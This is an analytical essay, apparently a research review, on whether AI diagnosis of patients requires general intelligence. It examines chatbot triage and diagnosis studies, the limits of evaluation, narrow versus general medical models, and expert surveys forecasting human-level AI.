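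Afterwards, 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician. A chatbot counted as accurate if that diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. The four chatbots that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, which didn't. The two that asked standard questions scored 77.5% between them and the two that chose their own scored 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. One chatbot asked the same fixed questions whatever the user answered and was still clearly more accurate than the user-led one, so for everyday complaints, asking questions apparently mattered more than choosing them cleverly.

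Breda and colleagues also gave 517 of the transcripts to clinicians, whose lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the AI's. But the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so this comparison is a better test of interpreting an interview than of conducting one. The reference standard was also just what the participants remembered their doctors saying.

Newer models don't always ask questions before giving advice either. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested OpenAI's chat-latest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four invented patients whose serious problems emerged only gradually. One patient wrote that they were throwing up, maybe from food poisoning, and only later mentioned that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When another described a sore calf after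 a long journey, all three models gave advice for a strained muscle before asking anything that might point to a blood clot.

In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a single question. Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, and the number fell to 0. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medicines. The test had only four cases, each run once per model, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. It does show that a short instruction can stop models from giving advice too early without ensuring that they ask the right questions.

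### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it that month, when it apparently ran on a small model called gpt-5-mini (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 vignettes and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

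The best-known result is that it under-rated 51.6% of emergencies. It also over-rated 64.8% of the cases that were safe to monitor at home. The emergency figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis. The researchers tested four more obvious emergencies separately, and ChatGPT Health missed none of them:

| Emergency | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
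| Worsening asthma | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 0 of 128 |

Across all six conditions, it under-rated 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in ordinary use, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In one answer, the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting, according to Ramaswamy in Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT Health shows worrisome "blind spots" in real-world clinical test cases* (2026). It had the facts, so this was a failure of reasoning. In the ketoacidosis case, all five errors occurred when the message included test results, and none when it didn't. The chatbot's explanations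 suggest that it gave too much weight to the normal values among them. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted 13.3% of the time when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they hadn't, mostly towards less urgent care.

But the test ruled out the conversation that might have prevented some of these errors. The prompt required a single letter as the answer, and told the chatbot to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the 60 vignettes through six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only one version of each vignette and varied the form of the question and answer. On the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, the proportion of answers that were not urgent enough changed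 a great deal:

| Form of the test | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 17% |
| Patient's own words, answered freely | 50% |
| Patient's own words, answered with one letter | 21% |

Every free-form answer that counted as a miss had told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Many also told the patient to go to an emergency department if, for example, a home test showed a high level of ketones. The scoring had no category for such conditional advice, so it was usually recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked a sample of the answers didn't think the asthma patient necessarily needed to go to an emergency department.

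How well the newer models did on the test depends on what counts as a miss. ChatGPT Health wasn't among them, so these results don't show whether OpenAI has fixed the product. The models had the most consistent trouble with the asthma patient described by symptoms alone, where most answers fell short in every format. The models may share a weakness, or the reference standard may be stricter than many doctors would be. Following real asthma patients to see who got worse would help show which explanation is right.

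### AI Consult in Nairobi, and what text can't convey

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, a language model tool called AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. The clinician talks to the patient, does the examination and decides whether to follow the advice. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda published a study of nearly 40,000 visits in which the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*.

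A randomised trial followed in 2026. ReachMD reports that it involved 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do. Of these, 52 had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford chatbot trial, so this result also comes from an old model. epocrates reports the results for 9,691 patients. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used the tool found that it led to more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, not a significant difference.

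The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If each group had about 4,850 patients, a 2.0% failure rate means 97 failures. Preventing 16% of them would have spared about 16 people, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that decisions that look better will make patients noticeably healthier.

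Text-based tools also depend on someone to examine the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who listened to a baby's chest through a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed the defect. AI Consult may have made her more careful, but it couldn't have detected the whoosh itself, and neither could AMIE or ChatGPT Health.

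Patients can report some signs, such as a swollen calf, but a parent can't describe a child's heart murmur. Brodeur and colleagues expect future systems to use live video and the patient's tone of voice, but somebody would still have to examine a painful abdomen by hand.

### Which failures are evidence that general intelligence is needed

The limits of text are poor evidence for the necessity claim. An excellent doctor working through a chat window couldn't hear a heart murmur either, so the obstacle can't be a lack of intelligence. A nurse with a stethoscope could supply the missing information to a fairly simple program. But these limits affect when a machine could carry out a whole consultation, because someone or something has to examine the patient.

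Failures of reasoning seem more promising as evidence. ChatGPT Health identified the signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting, a mistake similar to the one McCarthy imagined MYCIN making with cholera. In both cases, the advice did not reflect what the medical facts meant for the patient. But such errors may not take much intelligence to fix. Fraile Navarro and colleagues instructed the models to consider how serious a condition was separately from how urgently the patient needed care. In a single run, GPT-5.3 Instant then got 90% of the vignettes right, compared with between 74% and 87% in the other formats. One run is weak evidence, but if a paragraph of instructions can correct these errors, they probably don't come from a lack of general intelligence.

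AMIE's inability to tell when it was wrong looks harder to fix with instructions. This makes it risky to let a machine decide which patients need a doctor, even if it diagnoses most of them correctly. But if doctors are no better at recognizing their own errors, a machine doesn't need this ability to match them. Doctors guard against their errors partly by getting second opinions and telling patients to come back if they don't improve, and a machine could do both.

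Blois and McCarthy would have expected machines to fail at the conversation with the patient, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *SymptomAI*, a fixed list of questions worked as well as questions the model chose for itself, so drawing out the facts doesn't always take general intelligence. Doctors use lists too, and a routine question about recent operations would have uncovered the breathless man's knee surgery. But the fixed list still needed a general-purpose language model to interpret the answers, a task INTERNIST-1 left to a doctor.

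A list also works only if its writers thought of the right question and the patient is willing to answer it. Someone who books a visit about a cough but wants to talk about a pregnancy or low mood may need an interviewer who notices the hesitation and earns their trust. That takes the kind of common sense about people that critics had in mind, and it is the best remaining reason to think that the open start of a consultation needs something close to general intelligence. The two patients the Boston researchers had to exclude revealed their real concerns while talking to AMIE. A trial that deliberately recruited such patients would test whether that level of intelligence is necessary much better than another set of vignettes would.

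## AI doctors as a sign of human-level AI, and why the claim is hard to test

If diagnosis needs something close to general intelligence, a machine that worked as well as a doctor would be a sign that human-level AI was near. In February 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed AI doctors as one such sign in his *MIT Technology Review* article *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He called these early warning signs "canaries", and the others included self-driving cars and programs that set their own learning problems.

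### What Etzioni asked for

Later that year, in the Stanford HAI interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni said he was tired of speculation about when human-level AI would arrive and wanted "trip wires" that people could observe. If a machine tripped one, human-level AI was much closer than he had thought. Otherwise, it was probably still decades or even centuries away.

In a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why AI doctors could signal the arrival of superintelligent robots* (2020), Etzioni granted that AI could already analyze medical images with superhuman accuracy, but he considered this a narrow part of a doctor's job. An AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. It wouldn't need to pass for a human, but it would have to come close to human doctors "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances".

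This tests whether AI can do most of a doctor's job, regardless of whether it has permission to practise, so a product's slow uptake is not evidence that AI lacks that ability.

Some of what Etzioni asked for now exists. In the Boston study, AMIE interviewed patients and drafted reasonable plans for their care. It hardly consulted doctors, though. It sent each doctor a summary and a transcript before the visit, but the doctor couldn't discuss the case with it. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they'd had no chance to read what it sent.

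The evidence is weakest on how AI handles unanticipated circumstances. Brodeur and colleagues analyzed 98 patients from a period in which the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits, so their results leave out about 93% of the visits. Participants needed a computer, an account on the clinic's website and English as their main language. About half of them were under 50, whereas people over 60 made over half of all the visits. On this evidence, AI has not yet reached the AI-doctor milestone, but it is much closer than in 2020.

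A canary also has to collapse early enough to be useful. Etzioni rejected the Turing Test as a canary because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. The same objection applies to AI doctors if the necessity claim is strictly true. They can give an early warning only if their work requires much of general intelligence but not all of it. Etzioni expected "ample time" to prepare after a canary collapsed, but the warning is likely to be shorter if a doctor's work requires more of general intelligence.

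*Artificial Canaries*, a later paper that tries to work out in detail how to identify and use such signs, describes its method as a prototype. Even if AI doctors succeeded completely, the result would be hard to interpret, for several reasons.

### The best diagnosticians are general-purpose models

AMIE and MAI-DxO both ran on general-purpose models. Suppose a later general-purpose model matched doctors on every kind of patient. Somebody who believes diagnosis requires human-level intelligence could point out that it took a general-purpose model to do it, while somebody who disagrees could list everything the model still does badly. Both would have predicted the model's success, so it wouldn't settle their disagreement.

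Two papers compare general models with specialised medical ones, which might seem to help test the claim. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 language models and found that the general ones consistently did better. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20%, but a small general model with no such training had the highest average score.

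Other results favor specialized models. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, and found that the medical training helped on most of its tests. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026), KMed-31B, a fairly small medical model, beat GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on a set of difficult health conversations. But it scored below the leading companies' general models on published cases that ask for a diagnosis or the next step in management.

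These comparisons show that medical training helps and that a better general model helps too. They can't show whether generality is necessary, because the medical models are themselves general language models with extra medical training. KMed-31B had learned a great deal about ordinary life and language before it learned any medicine, so it would not count as a narrow system even if it clearly won.

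### "Human-level" has no agreed measure

The two sides could settle their disagreement if they agreed on whether the successful model had human-level intelligence. But Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" has shifted since the term spread beyond technical papers.

*AGI is Here* judges Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 by four criteria. It says it is hard to deny that these models can reason, plan and achieve goals. Only the fourth criterion, being flexible enough to attempt most tasks a human can, is open to debate, because the models can't do things like make a peanut butter sandwich. The essay tentatively attributes this to the software around the models.

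If such a model became an excellent doctor, that would be consistent with the necessity claim by the essay's standard, because the model would count as generally intelligent. The main expert surveys use a much higher threshold, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The model would miss that threshold because of the sandwich alone, so by that standard its success as a doctor would refute the claim.

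People also tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had only used brute force. The historian Pamela McCorduck called the pattern an "odd paradox", because it left AI researchers with only the problems they had not yet solved.

The Jargon File listed human-level vision as an AI-complete problem, but in 2020 Etzioni described superhuman reading of medical scans as a narrow slice of a doctor's work. He also told Stanford HAI that he would begin a true Turing Test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays. Language models now do well on exams of this kind, and few people treat that as proof of human-level intelligence. Etzioni planned to ask further questions after the SAT, so he hasn't necessarily changed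 his standard, but the exam no longer seems like much of an obstacle.

Sometimes people are right to decide that a task doesn't require general intelligence after all. Chess programs beat everybody at chess and can do nothing else, so chess evidently doesn't require it. But if people decided this automatically whenever a machine mastered a task, they would never count success in diagnosis as evidence of general intelligence, even if the machine had it. The best protection is to write down in advance what would count as evidence. Etzioni's list was a reasonable attempt, although people could easily disagree about what qualifies as "a wide range of tasks".

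### The human level depends on the test

Researchers need to know how good doctors are to find out whether a machine matches them. In *Artificial Intelligence Increases the Agreement among Physicians Classifying Focal Skeleton/Bone Marrow Uptake*, ten physicians judged whether the same scans of patients with Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, showed suspicious spots in the bones. Their average kappa was 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and individual pairs ranged from 0.25 to 0.80. A machine that copied one of these physicians could therefore score well or badly depending on which other physician's answers were used as the standard.

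Doctors' scores vary even more from test to test. Unaided doctors were right in 65% of the consultations in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. On written vignettes, they averaged 67% in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Differential Diagnosis* and 71% in a study by Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*. Microsoft's doctors did much worse:

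| Test | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's game with journal cases, no references | about 22% |
| The same game, with references | about 36% |
| Microsoft's emergency cases | about 47% |
| Simulated primary care consultations (right answer in first three) | 65% |
| Vignettes (right answer in first three) | 67% |
| Vignettes used by Richens and colleagues | 71% |

The tests differ in difficulty and in how they count a correct answer, so the table can't be used to rank doctors. A program that scored 50% would be far better than doctors on the first test and far worse on the last.

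The reference standard can be wrong too. Suppose the standard is an expert panel's diagnoses, and the panel is wrong about 10 patients out of 100. A perfect diagnostician would score 90%, and a machine that gave the same diagnoses as the panel, including the wrong ones, would score 100%, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the machine was better.

A test is more likely to count an AI's wrong diagnosis as correct when the doctor who supplies the answer has seen the AI's suggestions. Kueper (2023), in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, discusses a study of 102,059 online visits through the American company K Health. The clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84.2% of the visits and at the top in 60.9%. But *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* points out that these figures measure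 agreement rather than accuracy, because the clinicians had access to the list. Whenever a clinician accepted a wrong suggestion, the study would have counted it as a success for the AI.

### How many odd cases a test would need

The claim that diagnosis requires human-level AI depends most on patients with rare diseases or unusual forms of common ones. A machine could correctly diagnose thousands of sore throats without providing any evidence that it could diagnose these patients.

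A simple calculation gives an idea of how large a test would have to be. Suppose a machine fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The probability that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If a machine has no failures in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It relies on ln(1 − *p*) being close to −*p* when *p* is small.

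The supervising physicians never had to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations. That is reassuring, but by the rule of three the true rate of necessary stops could be as high as 3%. If each of the clinic's about 40,000 patients had one conversation, a physician might need to stop up to 1,200 conversations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
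| 0.1% | 3,000 |

These numbers are manageable for ordinary patients. For odd ones they are not, because a hospital has to wait for them to turn up. Harada, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List*, studied 381 people who had walked into a Japanese hospital's clinic and then needed admission within 30 days. Only 31 of them, or 8.1%, had an uncommon disease in an atypical form. At that rate, finding 300 such patients would take about 3,700 admissions of this kind:

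300 / (31/381) ≈ 3,700

Harada and colleagues needed three years to collect their 381 patients, so at that rate the same hospital would need about 29 years. A large group of hospitals could do it much faster, but they would have to agree on the final diagnoses, and doctors are most likely to disagree about unusual cases.

Even this is optimistic, because the rule of three applies only when there are no failures, and a machine that matches doctors will sometimes fail, as they do. Comparing two failure rates that are both above zero usually takes many more cases. Also, 300 unusual patients might have 300 different problems, with only one example of each. No test of a practical size could rule out a kind of case that no narrow machine can handle. A large test could show only that such cases are uncommon, though that would be enough to refute the stronger claim about most visits.

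### Excuses for failure and success

The Japanese patients had used a symptom checker, a program that asked them around 20 questions on a tablet and listed ten possible diseases. The list included the final diagnosis for only 45.1% of them. A sceptic could take this as evidence that narrow programs can't diagnose real people, but somebody who believes in such programs could blame the data, because Harada and colleagues describe differences in how patients enter their symptoms as a major problem. When a program does well on vignettes, the sceptic could just as reasonably dismiss the result, because vignettes often describe typical cases.

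Either excuse may be correct, and we can find out which by giving doctors the same information the program had. If doctors could diagnose the Japanese patients from what those patients had typed, missing data would not explain the program's failure, but if they couldn't, it probably would. Harada and colleagues made no such comparison, so we can't tell from their study which excuse is correct. Doctors' scores can also show when a test is too easy, since a test on which nearly every doctor gets full marks doesn't measure much.

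### A narrow system that matches doctors

The clearest evidence against the necessity claim would be a program with no general ability that diagnosed unselected patients as well as doctors do. A program that only used a table of diseases and probabilities, for example, would also avoid the argument about definitions, because nobody thinks such a table is generally intelligent.

The network built by Richens and colleagues at the British company Babylon Health is a good example of how much a narrow system can do. It links hundreds of diseases to their symptoms and risk factors. Such networks usually rank diseases by how probable they are, given the patient's findings. Richens and colleagues instead had theirs estimate how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a doctor could cure one disease and change nothing else.

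Take an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Suppose the network puts the probability of emphysema, a lung disease common in smokers, at 60%, and the probability of angina, pain from a poorly supplied heart, at 40%. Emphysema is more probable, but if the patient has it, curing it might remove only 0.1 of the three symptoms on average. Curing angina might remove two:

Emphysema: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

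Angina: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

The new method therefore puts angina first, as a good doctor would. On 1,671 vignettes, it scored 77.26%, compared with 72.52% for the usual method and an average of 71.40% for 44 doctors. The gains were largest for rare diseases. Schwartz and his co-authors thought in 1987 that programs would have to reason about causes, and this result suggests that doing so helps. But the program was narrow, so reasoning about causes doesn't seem to require general intelligence.

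The program in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Differential Diagnosis* also beat doctors on vignettes. Its first three suggestions included the right disease 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the doctors, and it still did better than they did when the symptoms were vague. But neither study included real patients, and each case had already been written up as a list of findings. The Japanese symptom checker was tested on real patients, and it listed the right disease for only 14.5% of those with atypical symptoms. It was a different program, so the other two may not show the same drop.

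A newer kind of narrow system learns from medical records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on 115 billion events, such as diagnoses and tests, from the records of 118 million patients. Comet predicts the next event in a patient's record much as a language model predicts the next word. It has learned from far more patients than any doctor will see, but it depends on doctors and nurses to create those records.

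That dependence would be a problem in any test of a narrow system. A nurse who interviews the patient and chooses what to enter may be supplying the common sense, and if a language model does this instead, the system is no longer narrow. In a clean test, patients would enter their own answers and instruments would supply the measurements. The test would include everybody who came to the clinic, including the pregnant and mentally ill patients whom the Boston study left out, and would compare the program with doctors who had the same information. It would also count the cases in which the program gave no proper answer, whereas Harada and colleagues excluded 56 patients because the symptom checker had suggested fewer than ten diseases.

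If a narrow system passed such a test, it would refute the necessity claim, at least for the kinds of case tested. A failure would prove much less, because someone might build a better narrow system the next year. The claim would gain support if narrow systems stopped improving even with more medical data, while general models kept improving on the same patients. Comet shows no sign of such a plateau so far, since its larger versions did better than its smaller ones.

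### A good diagnostician that fails elsewhere

A general-purpose model that diagnosed as well as doctors but failed at a wide range of other intellectual work could also be evidence against the necessity claim. This may be the easier test to run, because such models already do well on diagnosis and still have obvious weaknesses. In a 2026 review of the evidence on AI progress, the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

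But many good doctors would also run a café badly, and nobody doubts that they have human-level intelligence. So the other tasks would have to be ones most adults can learn, such as keeping a household's accounts for a year or organizing a family's move. The model would also need suitable tools. Otherwise its defenders could blame any failure on the software around it, as *AGI is Here* does with the sandwich.

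Chow's version of the sufficiency claim would then depend on whether the developers could fix the model's other weaknesses with the same training methods. Nobody has yet completed even the medical half of this test, because no study has compared a general-purpose model with doctors on everybody who walks into a clinic.

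## What expert surveys on human-level machine intelligence imply for the date

Nobody has yet shown whether diagnosis needs general intelligence. People who believe it does can try to estimate when diagnosis will be automated by asking when machines will have general intelligence. AI researchers have been answering versions of that question for more than fifty years, and their recent answers range from the 2040s to the 22nd century, depending mostly on how the question is worded. Even if we had a reliable date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), diagnosis could be automated earlier.

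### The 2012–2013 survey

At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of those who voted thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite this vote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist.

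The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents could also tick "never", and 16.5% did so for the 90% level. The invitations went to four groups:

| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
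| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 is the same as that of the largest group, whose members attended a conference about building general intelligence. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that such people might be predisposed to expect it early and that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, so 2050 is probably a fairer summary than 2040.

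A machine could meet this definition of HLMI by doing most human professions, even if it couldn't do a doctor's. A predicted date for this kind of HLMI is therefore weak evidence of when machines will be able to diagnose patients.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Later surveys used a stricter definition. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has worked with university researchers to survey people who publish at the leading AI conferences. The first survey, from 2016, defined HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

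Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 versions of the survey were told to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. These versions also added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

A smaller, randomly chosen set of respondents was asked about jobs instead of tasks. Their question was when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers.

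| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and her co-authors derived these years from three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 10% or 50%, so the years are not medians.

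*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a similar survey that another group ran in 2019, reports a 50% chance that machines will be able to do "every or almost every task" people can do now by 2060. AI Impacts also surveyed researchers in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists those results as "coming soon", so the 2023 figures are the latest from the series.

### The question about surgeons

No survey in the AI Impacts series included a question about when machines would be able to diagnose patients. None of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was medical, and its four occupations were surgeon, truck driver, retail salesperson and AI researcher. AI Impacts (2022) asked how many years would pass before each job was "fully automatable".

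In 2016 the respondents gave surgery a 50% chance of being automated by 2053, eight years before their date for HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports that the date for surgeons was later in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016, although it moved earlier from 2022 to 2023.

The survey question about surgeons is a poor proxy for diagnosis, because surgery requires manual skill as well as judgement. The dates forecast for surgeons could be right even if machines learn to diagnose decades earlier.

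The 2023 survey also asked people to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. Healthcare practitioners and technicians came third with 56 mentions, after computing and mathematics with 91 and the sciences with 77. Respondents may have been thinking of nurses, surgeons or family doctors, so the ranking doesn't show that they considered diagnosis especially hard. Their top choice also looks doubtful now, given how well AI does mathematics.

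### The 2026 expert panel

The newest large survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 12 minutes for the 2016 survey.

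The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would still count if running it cost up to five times as much as paying a person.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then estimated the year, assuming this would happen. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

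It would be a mistake to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, because the date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. For somebody who held exactly the median expert's views, the chance by 2050 would be:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% by 2065. If the overall chance rose in a straight line between the two dates, it would reach 50% in about 2057.

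Some specialists forecast nearer milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's dates had become slightly earlier by mid-2026. AI could reach this milestone without being able to interview a patient, so the milestone is a weaker guide than LEAP's question to when diagnosis will be automated.

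### Milestones that came early

The 2016 respondents expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students, but it took less than ten. In 2023 respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem without human help, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025 the LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these by 2040, but their question also counted cases where AI only gave substantial help.

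Some language and programming milestones also came early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but language models could do so about three years earlier. LEAP asked how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. At the start of its spring 2026 survey, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

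Physical milestones have been slower to arrive. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee within about six years, which was too early. The 2023 respondents expected AI to master most of the 39 tasks within ten years, but thought wiring a new house would take 17.

So the forecasters were too cautious about reasoning and, in at least this case, too optimistic about manual skill. Diagnosis is mostly reasoning, once somebody has examined the patient. If the same pattern holds in medicine, machines will match doctors at diagnosis earlier than the surveys suggest, and match surgeons later. A few milestones are weak evidence for this, though, and mathematics has the advantage that a computer can check a proof, whereas a clinic may have to wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

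### Wording moves the answers by decades

The AI Impacts surveys used two types of question about dates. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The others estimated the probability that it would happen within a set number of years. Both types measure the same belief, and the survey software assigned respondents to one or the other at random, so the two groups' answers should have agreed.

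Adamczewski (2024) collected the median raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| | All tasks (HLMI) | All jobs (full automation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

People who named a number of years thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The wording of the question alone therefore moved the date for a 50% chance from about 2043 to about 2063.

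The gap between the dates for tasks and jobs is even stranger. The 50% date for jobs was about 70 years later than the one for tasks in 2023, and more than 60 years later in each of the other two surveys. But a job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably also do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Respondents asked about jobs had first considered four particular occupations and named one that would be hard to automate, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have been thinking about when employers would actually use the machines, despite the instruction not to. If so, part of the gap reflects the delay they expected between machines being able to do the work and employers using them.

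Adamczewski found that people have reported the survey's earlier date for tasks far more widely than its later date for jobs. When Grace (2022) first announced the 2022 results, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she warned that the headline date was biased because it left out the question about jobs. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He advises against reducing the survey to a single year because the experts disagree so much. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

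LEAP has had trouble with wording too. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each description. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But somebody who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could still think there is no chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

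### Who answers, and how fast they change their minds

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't answer. To guard against bias, the survey's organisers offered $50, described the topic vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views, and compared those who answered with those who didn't. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. If more of them had responded, the forecast would have been a little earlier.

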